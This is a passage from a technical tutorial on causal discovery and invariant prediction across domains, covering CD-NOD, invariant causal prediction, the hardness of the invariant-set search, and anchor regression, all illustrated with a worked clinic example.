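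CD-NOD also assumes faithfulness, meaning that variables are independent only when the graph implies it, not because two effects happen to cancel. Clinics A and C, where no variable's own distribution differs, break this assumption. In step 2, the procedure finds every variable independent of D and removes all three edges, so it would report that no mechanism had changed. Adding clinic B to the data would solve the problem, because the variance of X2 is 21 there and 3 at the other two.

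Any hidden confounders must be constant within each domain, such as a hospital-wide policy that affects both dosing and discharge when each hospital is a domain. A doctor's unrecorded impression of each patient would violate this requirement because it varies within a hospital.

*Joint Causal Inference from Multiple Contexts* (Mooij, Magliacane and Claassen, 2016) relaxes this restriction by replacing the single domain label with any number of context variables, such as hospital, year and scanner. The analyst pools the data and runs an existing causal discovery algorithm on all the variables together. The combined analysis can handle hidden confounders or feedback loops if the algorithm can. Arrows from context variables to measured ones show which mechanisms each context variable affects, so an analyst might learn that a new scanner changed one measurement and a new year changed another.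 This requires the context variables to vary separately. If every hospital has its own model of scanner, no analysis can separate the effect of the hospital from that of the scanner.

The analyst can add background knowledge about the contexts as optional assumptions. One is that no measured variable causes a context variable, which fails if, for example, the context is a treatment that a doctor chose after seeing the measurements. A stronger one is that context and measured variables have no hidden common cause. Mooij and colleagues show how this can fail even in a randomised experiment. Suppose a coin flip decides which plants receive sugar dissolved in water and which receive nothing. If the data include only the sugar, the analyst will conclude that sugar makes plants grow, even if the water did. A hospital label carries the same risk, because everything else that differs between the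 hospitals varies with the label.

### Counting the changes under each graph

*Towards Causal Representation Learning* proposed the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, which holds that a change of domain usually alters only a few mechanisms. *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* (Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf, 2022) uses this hypothesis to choose between causal graphs. Data from a single domain usually can't distinguish between several graphs that imply the same conditional independences. For the clinics there are three such graphs, all of which imply that X1 and X2 are independent given Y. Each graph writes the joint distribution as a different product of conditional distributions. A graph's Mechanism Shift Score is the number of factors in its product that differ between two domains, summed over all pairs of domains. The method chooses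 the graph with the lowest score.

Between clinics A and B, the true chain has two changed factors, P(X1) and P(X2 given Y). If Y caused both X1 and X2, the factors would be P(Y), P(X1 given Y) and P(X2 given Y), and all three differ. The reversed chain also has three changes, in P(X2), P(Y given X2) and P(X1 given Y). The true graph wins, but other differences between clinics give other results:

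| What differs | X1 → Y → X2 (true) | X1 ← Y → X2 | X1 ← Y ← X2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| v and c (clinics A and B) | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| v only, from 1 to 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| c only, from 1 to 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| The sign of c (clinics A and C) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When only c differs, the true graph scores the same as the one in which Y causes X1, and CD-NOD cannot tell them apart either. The tie is harmless if the target also differs only in c, because P(Y given X1) is stable under both graphs. The choice of graph matters if v might differ too. If severity does cause admission risk, a change in the mechanism of X1 would also change P(Y given X1). In the last row, the score cannot separate the graphs because of the same cancellation that makes CD-NOD fail, but it still detects one changed factor under each graph.

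Perry and colleagues prove that, under faithfulness, no graph can score lower than the true one. When a variable's mechanism changes, its factor changes in every other graph too, and a wrong graph may have additional changes. Comparing domains in pairs helps when there are several. For example, suppose three clinics each differ from clinic A in one respect: one has v = 4, one has c = 2, and one has a variance of 2 for the noise in Y. Across all four clinics together, every factor of every graph changes at least once, so the three graphs tie at 3 changes each. Adding up the changes over the six pairs of clinics gives 9 for the true chain, 13 for the graph where Y causes both other variables, and 17 for the reversed chain.

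With enough domains, the true graph is likely to win outright. Suppose that each mechanism differs between two domains with probability ρ, and that K graphs imply the same independences. The probability that the true graph alone has the lowest score is then at least

1 − K(1 − ρ(1 − ρ))^m,

where m is half the number of domains, rounded down. The product ρ(1 − ρ) is the probability that one variable's mechanism stays fixed between two domains while a neighbour's changes, which is the kind of contrast that reveals direction. It is largest when ρ is one half and falls to zero if mechanisms never change or always do. For the clinics K is 3, and even with ρ at one half the formula guarantees a 95% chance only from 30 domains upwards. For six hospitals it gives a negative number, which is no guarantee at all. The method may well do better than this bound, but the theorem offers little reassurance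 to a study with few sites.

Perry and colleagues also ran simulations, mostly with six variables. When they supplied the correct answer to every test, counting changes over pairs of domains identified the whole graph once there were enough domains. Pooling all the domains, as CD-NOD does in its first stage, identified only the set of equivalent graphs. The advantage was smaller when very few or nearly all mechanisms changed. They then ran actual statistical tests on three domains of 500 cases each. The kernel test gave the best balance between finding arrows and getting them right, and a test based on linear correlations did noticeably worse. Pooling had high precision but left more arrows undecided. An older method that counts changes in the coefficients of linear models performed almost as well as the kernel version, although most of the simulated relationships were not linear.

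Perry and colleagues' one real dataset covers 11 proteins in cells under nine experimental conditions. The arrows they inferred mostly matched the accepted network, and the mismatches were in places where earlier studies disagree or suspect feedback loops. But they started from the accepted network with its undetermined arrows removed, so this tested only how well their method finds the directions of edges, not whether it can find the edges.

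An earlier theorem for pairs of variables assumes that both the distribution of the cause and the mechanism of the effect vary across domains. In *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning*, Reizinger, Guo and colleagues (2024) prove that variation in just one of them is enough to determine which variable is the cause, again assuming faithfulness. They also connect this result to methods that learn hidden causal variables from raw data.

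### From the list of changes to a predictor

Once the graph and the list of changes are known, an analyst can build a predictor by writing the joint distribution as a product of mechanisms, removing the factors that may change, and calculating the distribution of Y from the rest. Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria (2019) introduced this method in *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, where the analyst supplies a selection diagram from prior knowledge. In the clinic example, removing P(X1) and P(X2 given Y) leaves P(Y given X1).

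Deleting a mechanism can differ from dropping a variable. Suppose that 20% of patients have a disease that causes pain, and that doctors give a painkiller to 80% of those with the disease and 30% of the others. This prescribing policy varies between hospitals. Among patients on the drug, 40% of those with the disease and 5% of the others still have pain. Without the drug, pain is more common in both groups. No set of predictors is invariant. P(disease given drug) depends on the policy, P(disease given pain) depends on how many patients take the drug, and P(disease given drug and pain) also depends on the policy.

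The joint distribution is P(disease) × P(drug given disease) × P(pain given disease, drug). Crossing out the middle factor leaves two stable ones, which still use the drug to interpret the pain. For a patient who has pain despite the drug, they give a probability of

(0.2 × 0.4) / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 67%.

An ordinary model fitted at the training hospital would predict 84%, because there the prescription is evidence of disease. At a hospital that gives the drug to half its patients whether or not they have the disease, the correct answer is 67%. The stable predictor gives up some accuracy at the training hospital, but its predictions do not depend on the prescribing policy. Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that deleting mechanisms finds stable predictors in strictly more situations than searching for stable conditional distributions.

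All of this depends on the list being right, and small samples tend to cause the more dangerous error, which is to treat a changing mechanism as stable. CD-NOD makes this error when a statistical test misses a real difference, because it then removes the edge between the variable and the domain. Suppose two clinics both have v = 1, but c is 1 at one and 1.2 at the other. With 50 patients from each, a test of the two slopes at the usual 5% level detects the difference only about 29% of the time. With 500 patients from each, it almost always does. Missing such a small difference matters little if c at the new clinic is also close to 1. But the difference may be the only sign in the training data that the medical test depends on local policy, and c may be much further from 1 at the new clinic because of its policy.

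Ten variables at six hospitals give 150 comparisons for each graph, so at the 5% level seven or eight stable mechanisms would appear to change by chance. Perry and colleagues reduce these false alarms by dividing the threshold by the number of variables, which also makes real changes harder to detect. Between clinics A and B, the true graph has only one fewer change than its closest competitor, so one false alarm on P(Y given X1) would produce a tie. Almost every mechanism differs slightly between hospitals, so with very large samples a test can become powerful enough to flag them all. Perry and colleagues note that their method can still work if only a few of the changes are large enough to detect.

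Wrongly deleting a stable mechanism loses some accuracy everywhere, whereas wrongly keeping an unstable one can make the model fail at the new site. An analyst who is more worried about the second error can use a looser significance threshold. In the example with 50 patients per clinic, moving from the 5% level to the 20% level raises the chance of detecting the difference from 29% to about 56%, but it also wrongly flags one stable mechanism in five.

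## Searching for predictors whose relationship to the outcome is invariant

An analyst who only wants to predict Y does not need the full causal graph, only a set S of predictors for which P(Y given X_S) is the same in every training domain. The analyst can test any set for this property directly from the data. Peters and colleagues used this idea to develop invariant causal prediction (ICP), which looks for the causal parents of Y without modelling how the predictors affect one another.

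### Testing every set of predictors

ICP has three steps:

1. List every subset of the predictors, including the empty set, which gives everyone the same prediction.
2. For each subset S, test the hypothesis that P(Y given X_S) is the same in all domains. Discard S if the test rejects the hypothesis at a chosen level α, such as 5%.
3. Report the predictors that belong to every remaining subset.

Clinics A and B have two predictors and therefore four subsets. With enough patients, the tests give these results:

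| Set | Clinic A | Clinic B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Variance of Y is 2 | Variance of Y is 5 | Fails |
| X2 | Slope 0.67 | Slope 0.48 | Fails |
| X1 and X2 | Slopes 0.5 and 0.5 | Slopes 0.2 and 0.4 | Fails |
| X1 | Slope 1, error 1 | Slope 1, error 1 | Passes |

Only one set passes, so ICP reports X1, which is indeed the cause of severity.

Peters and colleagues offer two tests for linear models. One leaves out each domain in turn, fits a regression to the others, and checks whether the regression's errors in the omitted domain are larger than chance would explain. The other, which is faster, fits a single regression to the pooled data and checks whether the errors have the same mean and variance in every domain.

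The faster test can miss a change, as Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb (2026) show in *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-Environment Data*. In their example, X1 causes Y with a slope of 1, as at the clinics, but X2 is only a noisy measurement of X1. At one hospital X1 has variance 1 and the measurement noise has variance 4, and at the other the values are swapped. The slope of Y on X2 is 0.2 at the first hospital and 0.8 at the second, so X2 alone is not an invariant set. But the pooled regression has a slope of 0.5 and its errors have the same distribution at both hospitals, so X2 passes the faster test. X1 passes too, and because the two sets have no predictor in common, ICP reports nothing. The slower test would detect the change. If the noise in Y has variance 1, each hospital's rule has twice the squared error at the other hospital as at its own.

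### What ICP guarantees

With probability at least 1 − α, every predictor that ICP reports is a causal parent of Y. ICP reports only predictors that belong to every set that passed its test, so if the true set of causal parents passes, it contains all the reported predictors. ICP can therefore report a false cause only if the test wrongly rejects the true set, which happens with probability at most α.

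This argument depends on a single test, so the analyst doesn't have to correct α for the number of subsets tested, even though ten predictors give 1,024 of them. If another set passes when it should have failed, that can't add a false cause to the list, because an extra set in step 3 can only shorten it. ICP also gives a confidence interval for each causal coefficient by combining the intervals from all the sets that pass. These intervals contain the true coefficients with probability at least 1 − 2α.

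The guarantee requires the causal parents to be an invariant set. If the mechanism of Y differs between the training hospitals, the parents are not invariant, and ICP usually reports nothing. If some other set passes, ICP may report variables that are not direct causes, but Peters and colleagues prove that under certain assumptions it still reports only direct or indirect causes. They also suggest a weaker test for when the mechanism of Y may have changed in a few unknown domains. Assuming it changed in at most one of six hospitals, for example, a set passes if it is invariant across at least five of them. More sets pass this test, so ICP tends to report fewer causes.

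In simulations covering 100 settings, ICP kept its rate of false reports at or below the intended 5%, while each of the six other methods had an error rate of 40% or more in some settings. However, ICP had the highest rate of finding the complete set of causes in only 23 settings, compared with 54 for LiNGAM, a method that infers causal direction from noise that does not follow a normal distribution.

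### The yeast experiment

Peters and colleagues also tested ICP on measurements of the activity of 6,170 yeast genes. One domain consisted of 160 samples of ordinary yeast, and the other of 1,479 strains, each with one gene deleted. The deletions make it possible to check causal claims, because if ICP reports that gene A affects gene B, the activity of B should be unusual in the strain without A. The researchers counted a claim as correct if that activity fell in the top or bottom 1% of B's range in ordinary yeast. They divided the deletion strains into three groups and searched for each gene's causes using two groups at a time, so that no claim was checked on a strain used to find it.

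Because testing every subset of 6,170 genes would be impossible, the researchers first used a standard prediction method to select ten candidates for each target gene, then tested sets of up to three of them. They also adjusted the significance level to account for the large number of genes.

ICP made eight claims that Peters and colleagues could check, and six were correct. Random guesses would be right 9.2% of the time, and would get more than four out of eight right less than once in a thousand attempts. At most two of the eight strongest claims from each competing method were correct. ICP's results depended on the settings. When they lowered the minimum p-value for the best-fitting set from 0.1 to 0.01, ICP made 21 claims, of which nine were correct.

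Six out of eight is strong evidence that invariance can identify causes in real data, but eight claims is a small yield from thousands of genes. The experiment also did not measure how well the reported genes predict activity in a new domain.

### Finding causes and predicting well

Suppose clinic B had v = 1, like clinic A, so that the two clinics differed only in how the test responds to severity. Y would then have a variance of 2 at both clinics, so the empty set would pass. X1 would pass as before. X2 alone would fail, with slopes of 0.67 and 0.44, and so would X1 and X2 together. No predictor belongs to both of the sets that pass, so ICP would select no predictors.

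Yet X1 predicts Y very well. Its error is 1 at both clinics, half the error of predicting the average for everyone, and also 1 at clinic C. ICP leaves it out because, as with CD-NOD, data from clinics that differ only in c cannot show whether X1 causes Y or Y causes X1. An empty report therefore means that the evidence about causes is weak, and a stable predictor may still exist. In real data, many sets can pass at once. Peters and colleagues found 1,565 invariant sets among 8,192 in a survey of American school pupils.

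Even when ICP reports some predictors, they can be a poor basis for prediction. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which X1 and X3 cause Y, and X2 causes X3. We can think of X2 as the prescribed dose of a drug and X3 as its concentration in the blood. The link between dose and concentration is the same in every domain, so the dose can stand in for the concentration, and every invariant set contains X1 together with either X2 or X3. ICP reports only X1. X1 does cause Y, but P(Y given X1) changes between domains because the doses do, so a model fitted to X1 alone would be unstable.

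For prediction, choosing the invariant set with the smallest error makes more sense than taking the intersection. Zhang and colleagues place Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2018) in this line of work, which looks for invariant sets that carry over to unseen domains. They also describe stabilised regression (Pfister and colleagues, 2021), which combines the regressions from several invariant sets. When the clinics differ only in c, the set with the smallest error among those that pass is X1, which is the one we want.

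When the clinics differ only in v, both X1 alone and X1 with X2 pass, as noted earlier. ICP reports X1, while an analyst looking for the smallest error picks both predictors, because this cuts the error from 1 to 0.5. Using both is better if testing policy is the same everywhere, but at clinic C, where the policy differs, the error rises to 3.5. The training data contain no change in testing policy, so the analyst can't tell from them which choice is right.

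Small samples also affect the two goals differently. When a test lacks the power to reject an unstable set, ICP only becomes more cautious, but a search for the smallest error may select that set, because unstable predictors are often highly informative in the training domains. The looser significance threshold from the previous section is therefore more useful for prediction.

### Curved relationships and outcomes that are not numbers

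ICP's guarantee requires only a valid test of whether P(Y given X_S) is the same in every domain, such as the kernel test from the previous section, so the model can be nonlinear. Peters and colleagues also suggest a simpler test for when Y is a function of the predictors plus independent noise. The analyst fits any flexible regression to the pooled data and checks whether its errors have the same distribution in each domain.

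Another test uses quantiles, the values below which a given share of cases fall. Fu and Jiang (2026), in *Invariant quantile regression for heterogeneous environments*, describe how Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2018) apply it. For example, an analyst might use the pooled data to fit a curve that estimates the 90th percentile of Y at each value of X_S. If the set is invariant, about 10% of cases should lie above the curve in every hospital. Finding 20% above it in one hospital would be evidence of a change.

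Many medical outcomes are categories, such as whether a patient survived. For an outcome coded 0 or 1, Peters and colleagues fit a logistic regression to the pooled data and subtract the predicted probability from the outcome. They then test whether the average difference is the same in each domain. If it is not, the model predicts too many deaths at some hospitals and too few at others. This check is limited because a model can predict the right total at every hospital while overestimating the risk of some patients and underestimating that of others. Zhang and colleagues note that Kook and colleagues (2025) extend ICP to categorical, count and censored outcomes. An outcome is censored when, for instance, a study ends before a patient has had the event of interest, so we know only that the time to the event exceeds a certain length.

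More flexible tests protect against mistaking a badly fitted curve for a change between domains. But they usually need more data to detect a real change, so unstable sets of predictors are more likely to pass.

### Why the search is hard

The number of subsets doubles with every additional predictor, so ten predictors give 1,024 and thirty give more than a billion. ICP can stop early if the empty set passes, or if two sets with no predictor in common pass, because the final report must then be empty. To get a non-empty report, the analyst has to test all the subsets or restrict the search in advance. The analyst can assume that Y has at most a few causes, or select promising predictors first, as in the yeast experiment. If predictors are selected first, the guarantee also depends on the selection including all the causes.

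Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) show in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* that an algorithm is unlikely to avoid this growth in general. They consider a simplified problem, linear regression in two domains, where the variances and covariances of all the variables are known exactly, so there is no sampling error. They prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether any set of predictors has the same regression coefficients, not all zero, in both domains. An algorithm that always solved this problem in a time growing only as a power of the number of predictors could be adapted to efficiently solve every problem whose answers are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists, though nobody has proved it.

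The proof translates a logic puzzle, 3SAT, into a search for an invariant set. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "v1 or v2 or not v3", and solving it means deciding whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every clause holds. Of the eight possible combinations of values for the three variables in a clause, seven satisfy the clause. For each clause, Gu and colleagues create one predictor for each of these seven combinations. They add one predictor for the whole puzzle, so a puzzle with 100 clauses becomes a regression problem with 701 predictors.

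In the first domain, the predictors are uncorrelated and set up so that every predictor in the chosen set has a coefficient of exactly 1. In the second domain, predictors that represent contradictory choices are correlated, which moves their coefficients away from 1 if both are in the set. The extra predictor makes the coefficients match across the two domains only if the set contains exactly as many other predictors as there are clauses. An invariant set therefore represents one satisfying combination for each clause, with no contradictions, which is a solution to the puzzle.

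Each solution of the puzzle corresponds to exactly one invariant set, so the problem remains hard even when there is at most one invariant set. Gu and colleagues show that it is also hard if the full conditional distribution must be invariant, if each predictor is correlated with only a few others, or if an approximate answer is enough.

The result concerns the worst case, and its examples are artificial. It doesn't show that the search is hard for typical hospital data, and a study with ten predictors can test all 1,024 sets. It also doesn't rule out fast algorithms that use additional assumptions about how the domains differ, or algorithms that are usually fast but occasionally very slow. The obstacle is computing time rather than a shortage of data, because one of the methods described next, if given enough time, estimates the invariant coefficients using data as efficiently as ordinary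 regression does.

### Methods for larger problems

**EILLS.** Fan and colleagues introduced environment invariant linear least squares (EILLS) in 2024. Instead of running a series of tests, it minimises the average squared error plus a penalty. To compute the penalty, it averages the product of each selected predictor and the prediction error within each domain, squares these averages and adds them up. A domain's averages are all zero only when the coefficients are the best ones for that domain, so the penalty is zero only if the same coefficients are best in every domain. With a large enough penalty, EILLS in effect picks the most accurate invariant set of predictors. It drops an effect of Y if that effect's mechanism changes enough between the training domains, but may keep it otherwise.

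According to Gu and colleagues, EILLS recovers the causal coefficients if every set containing a predictor correlated with the noise in Y has different regression coefficients in at least two domains. This condition can fail even when the domains clearly differ. Suppose we compare clinic A with a clinic D that has v = 1 and c = 0.5. The slope of Y on X2 is 0.67 at both clinics, so EILLS does not penalize X2. The squared error when predicting from X2 is 0.67 at A and 1.33 at D, an average of 1, which is the same as for X1. The EILLS objective therefore does not favor the cause, X1, over the effect, X2. In a similar simulation by Zhang and colleagues, with 500 cases in each domain, EILLS frequently selected the anti-causal variable.

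**NegDRO** (Wang and colleagues, 2024) looks for coefficients that give the same mean squared error in every domain. It can handle hidden confounders, which ICP's standard tests cannot, and it does not search through subsets of predictors. As Zhang and colleagues explain, it requires strong assumptions. The whole system must be linear, and the domains may differ only through noise added to the variables.

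Clinics A and B break the second assumption because c differs between them, so a rule with equal errors at both can still predict badly elsewhere. The rule 0.488 X1 + 0.4 X2 has an error of about 0.53 at both clinics, well below the error of 1 for X1 alone. An analyst who looked only for small, equal errors would prefer this rule to the causal one, but its error at clinic C is 2.95.

To get around the hardness result, Gu and colleagues fit a regression to the pooled data with a penalty on the size of each coefficient. The penalty is heavier for predictors whose relationship to Y varies more between domains. A predictor's weight in the penalty is the smallest variation found among all sets of up to k predictors that include it, so a predictor that belongs to an invariant set of at most k predictors has a weight of zero.

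With k = 1 and clinics A and B, X1 has a weight of zero and X2 has a weight of about 0.22. Increasing the overall strength of the penalty moves the rule smoothly from the pooled regression to the causal one:

| Penalty | Rule | Error at A | Error at B | Error at C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.31 X1 + 0.38 X2 | 0.62 | 0.22 | 3.22 |
| Halfway | 0.65 X1 + 0.19 X2 | 0.71 | 0.42 | 1.75 |
| Full | X1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

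To recover the causal coefficients, the method requires the condition that EILLS needs, and each cause must also belong to an invariant set of at most k predictors. Suppose age and frailty both affect recovery, and the correlation between them differs between hospitals. Neither is then invariant on its own, so the method would penalise both with k = 1 but would find the pair with k = 2.

Gu and colleagues used k = 2 to predict the daily returns of two property companies from 199 other returns. They trained on two periods of 100 days, chose the penalty's strength on the next 200 days, and tested on four later periods. In the worst test period, the method explained on average 13% of the variance for one company and 5% for the other. The best competing method explained 5% for the first company and was slightly less accurate than predicting zero every day for the second. On climate data with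 420 predictors, the gain was small: errors were 2.5% to 4% lower than those of the lasso, a standard regression method that also penalises large coefficients. In both applications, the tuning used labelled data from an additional domain.

**Bayesian invariant prediction.** *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* gives each set of predictors a probability instead of a pass or fail. For each set, the method fits one model of Y to the pooled data and a separate model to each domain. If the set is invariant, the pooled model fits almost as well as the separate ones. The set's probability is proportional to its prior probability times the ratio of the pooled fit to the separate fit. With 100 patients from each of clinics A and B and equal prior probabilities, typical data would make X1 more than 10,000 times as probable as the empty set.

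When several sets are invariant, their probabilities show this directly, whereas ICP can return an empty set. The ratio does not favor sets that predict more accurately. If both clinics have v = 1, the empty set and X1 fit equally well under this criterion, and the choice between them depends largely on the prior. The exact calculation covers every subset, while an approximate version estimates a probability for each predictor. The approximate version handled 6,169 genes from the yeast data without preselection and was the most accurate of the methods compared.

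**Mixed-integer programming.** Zhang and colleagues represent each set of predictors with one on/off switch per predictor. They score a set by how much its coefficients and mean squared error vary between domains. Including the error resolves the case of clinics A and D, where X2 has the same slope but different errors. A standard solver then searches for the best set. For a large group of sets, it first allows the switches to take fractional values, which makes the problem easy and gives a bound on the best score any set in the group could have. If that bound is worse than the best score found so far, the solver discards the whole group without examining its members. If the analyst stops the search early, the solver reports how far the current score could be from the best one.

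The same solver can also be used to find causes. For each predictor, it finds the most invariant set that leaves that predictor out. If even that set's relationship to the outcome varies too much between domains, the predictor must belong to every invariant set and is therefore a cause. This method takes one search per predictor instead of a test of every subset. At clinics A and B, the only sets without X1 are the empty set and {X2}, and neither is invariant, so X1 is a cause. In simulations with ten predictors, the method found more of the true causes than ICP, and both kept false reports below 5%.

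The hardness result still applies, and the exact solver slows down rapidly as predictors are added. For larger problems, Zhang and colleagues add or remove one predictor at a time until the score stops improving. In their experiments, this search gave almost the same estimates as the exact solver and was the fastest method compared when there were fewer than 50 predictors. By itself, however, it isn't guaranteed to find the best set.

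**Invariant quantile regression.** Fu and Jiang look for a stable quantile, whereas all the methods so far look for a stable average or a stable full distribution. A model of the average could miss, for example, a complication that lengthens the longest tenth of hospital stays but leaves the typical stay unchanged. Fu and Jiang's method minimises a standard loss for quantile prediction plus a penalty like that of EILLS.

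A quantile can also be stable when the full distribution is not. Suppose the noise in severity has variance 1 at one clinic and 4 at another. ICP would reject X1 because the error variance differs between clinics. But the median severity of patients with X1 = x is x at both clinics, so the conditional median is invariant. The 90th percentile is not, since it is x + 1.28 at one clinic and x + 2.56 at the other. An analyst could therefore use X1 to predict median severity at a new clinic but should not rely on it to predict a range.

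Fu and Jiang prove that the invariant coefficients minimise the worst-case quantile loss over all target domains that preserve the quantile relationship. Their estimation guarantees apply only to the global minimiser, which an algorithm may fail to find. The penalty also enforces a weaker condition than invariance of the quantile, so it can sometimes fail to penalise an unstable set of predictors.

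| Method | What must be the same in every domain | Main additional assumption | Size of problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICP | Full distribution of Y given the set | None for avoiding false causes; varied domains for finding true ones | All subsets; 10 preselected genes in the yeast study |
| EILLS | Coefficients | Unstable sets show different coefficients | All subsets; 15 preselected predictors in Zhang and colleagues' comparison |
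| NegDRO | Mean squared error | Linear system; domains differ only in added noise | No search through subsets |
| Weighted penalty | Coefficients | Each cause belongs to a small invariant set | 420 predictors with k = 2 |
| Bayesian | Full distribution of Y given the set | Only one set is invariant | 10 preselected predictors exactly; 6,169 approximately |
| Mixed-integer | Coefficients and mean squared error | Unstable sets show different coefficients or errors | Exact for small problems; shortcut for larger ones |
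| Quantile | One chosen quantile | Unstable predictors show up at that quantile | Guarantee only for the best possible solution |

In a hospital study with 12 candidate predictors, an analyst has enough computing time to examine all 4,096 sets. The list of sets that pass is more informative than any single set, because it shows which predictors are interchangeable and which pass only because the training hospitals never differed in the relevant way. With hundreds of predictors, the analyst has to accept an approximate search or one of the additional assumptions in the table, and should check any such assumption against what is known about how the hospitals differ.

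## Trading accuracy against stability with anchor regression

The searches in the previous section either keep a predictor or drop it. Dropping the test result X2 costs accuracy but protects against any change in testing policy, however extreme. Most new clinics do not differ that much. If the next clinic's readings will probably run only a few points high, a rule that gives the test a small weight keeps some of its information and limits the error the shift causes. Gu and colleagues' weighted penalty produces such intermediate rules. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, choose among them according to the size of the shift the analyst wants to guard against.

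### The objective

An anchor is a recorded variable that may influence the predictors, the outcome or hidden confounders, but that none of them influences. A hospital label can serve as one, and so can a date. Let r be the residual, the outcome minus the prediction. With the domain label as the anchor, anchor regression chooses the linear rule that minimises

average of r² + (γ − 1) × average of (mean of r in the case's own domain)².

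The second term is the part of the residuals that the domain explains. It is large when the rule's predictions are too high at some hospitals and too low at others. For a numerical anchor, the prediction from a linear regression of r on the anchor replaces the mean.

At γ = 1 the penalty vanishes and the method is ordinary regression on the pooled data. Larger values of γ penalize the rule more heavily for being wrong on average in any domain. At γ = 0 the method ignores differences between domain means and fits only the variation within domains.

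Ordinary regression gives the same rule if the analyst first transforms the data. The analyst splits each value into its domain's mean and its deviation from that mean, multiplies the mean by √γ, and adds the two parts back together. With γ = 16, this is equivalent to regression on imaginary hospitals whose averages lie four times as far apart as the real ones. The usual standard errors and p-values from that regression are not valid. If the domains differ greatly in size, Rothenhäusler and colleagues advise giving them equal weight, because a few large ones can otherwise dominate the penalty.

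### Two clinics with offset readings

Take a variant of the running example in which c = 1 and v = 1 everywhere, but the two training clinics calibrate the test differently. One adds 1 to every reading of X2 and the other subtracts 1. The clinics are the same size. For a rule aX1 + bX2, the residual at a clinic with offset t is

(1 − a − b)X1 + (1 − b)e − bn − bt.

The last term is the clinic's mean residual, and its square is b² at both training clinics. The best a is 1 − b, which removes the first term. The objective is then (1 − b)² + b² + γb², and it is smallest at

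b = 1/(2 + γ).

The weight on the test falls smoothly as γ rises and never quite reaches zero.

| Rule | Weight on X2 | Error at a training clinic | Error at offset 4 | Error at offset 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 (ordinary regression) | 0.33 | 0.67 | 2.33 | 11.67 |
| γ = 5 | 0.14 | 0.78 | 1.08 | 2.80 |
| γ = 16 | 0.06 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 1.20 |
| X2 dropped | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At a new clinic with an offset of 4, ordinary regression does more than twice as badly as X1 alone, while the rule with γ = 16 does better than X1 alone, but only by 6% there and 10% at the old clinics. Each rule does worse than X1 alone once the offset exceeds √(2 + 2γ), which is 5.8 for γ = 16 and 2 for ordinary regression.

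### What γ guarantees

No rule has a lower error at offset 4 than the one with γ = 16, and 4 is the square root of 16. This is an instance of a general theorem. Collect the predictors, the outcome and any hidden variables H in a vector W, and suppose that the training data follow

W = BW + ε + MA,

where the matrix B holds the causal effects among the variables, ε is noise with mean zero, A is the anchor and M describes how the anchor shifts each variable. In the target domain, some other shift v replaces MA. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that, for every linear rule, the anchor objective equals the largest expected squared error over all shifts v that satisfy

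vvᵀ ≤ γ M E[AAᵀ] Mᵀ.

The inequality compares matrices and means that the square of any weighted sum of the components of v is at most γ times the average square of the same sum in the training shifts. The target may therefore move in the same directions as the training domains, up to √γ times as far. Since the objective equals the worst-case risk for every rule, the same rule minimises both.

The proof starts by solving the equations for W, which makes every variable a weighted sum of the components of ε + v. The residual of any linear rule therefore has the form wᵀε + wᵀv, where w depends on the rule and on B but not on the domain. The noise has mean zero and is independent of the shift, so the cross term averages to zero and the expected squared error is E[(wᵀε)²] + (wᵀv)². Under the bound on v, the largest possible value of the second term is γ times the average of (wᵀMA)². In the training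 data, wᵀMA is the mean residual in a domain and wᵀε is the deviation from that mean, so adding the two terms gives the objective.

The theorem allows hidden confounders and feedback loops. It also allows the anchor to act directly on the outcome, which invariant causal prediction does not. But it requires all the relationships to be linear, with the same coefficients in B in every domain, so it does not cover a clinic whose test responds more strongly to severity. The noise must have the same distribution in the target as in training, and the anchor must be independent of that noise.

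The guarantee covers only shifts in directions seen in training. If readings on two tests varied together in a fixed proportion across the training hospitals, for example, it covers only target hospitals where the two readings shift in that same proportion. Adding anchors widens the protection, but an anchor for a shift the target will never undergo reduces accuracy without any benefit.

### Large γ and instrumental variables

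As γ grows, anchor regression approaches instrumental-variable regression, which economists use to estimate causal effects despite hidden confounding. An instrument is a variable that changes a predictor, has no connection with the hidden confounders, and affects the outcome only through that predictor. Recall the drug example, in which doctors give higher doses to patients who look ill (H) and each unit of the drug lowers severity by one point. Suppose now that one hospital's protocol adds 1 to every dose and the other's subtracts 1:

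dose := A + H + u, with A = 1 or −1

Y := −dose + 2H + e.

The hospital is a valid instrument here because patients at the two hospitals look equally ill on average before treatment. Average doses at the two hospitals differ by 2 and average severity differs by −2, so comparing the averages gives the true effect, −1 per unit of dose. Anchor regression gives the dose a coefficient of −1 + 2/(2 + γ), which is 0 at γ = 0, −0.33 at γ = 1, and close to −1 when γ is large.

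This example comes from Rothenhäusler and colleagues, with the sign of the drug's effect changed. They use it to show that knowing the causal effect is not enough to decide how to predict. At a third hospital that adds 1.8 to every dose, the causal coefficient has a squared error of 5, ordinary regression 4.66, and anchor regression with γ = 5 about 4.28. The causal coefficient has the lowest error only when the shift is larger.

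If the hospitals differ in how ill their patients are, the offset enters H and the result reverses. The coefficient on the dose then rises towards +1 as γ grows, because a high dose is a sign of a sick patient. A rule with a coefficient of +1 has an error of 5 at every hospital, however ill its patients, whereas the causal coefficient has an error of 5 + 4t² at a hospital where H is higher by t. Rothenhäusler and colleagues found the same in their example of a shifted confounder, where the causal effect predicted worse than ordinary regression at every size of shift. A coefficient of +1 predicts severity well, but it is a terrible basis for choosing a dose because it is not the dose's causal effect.

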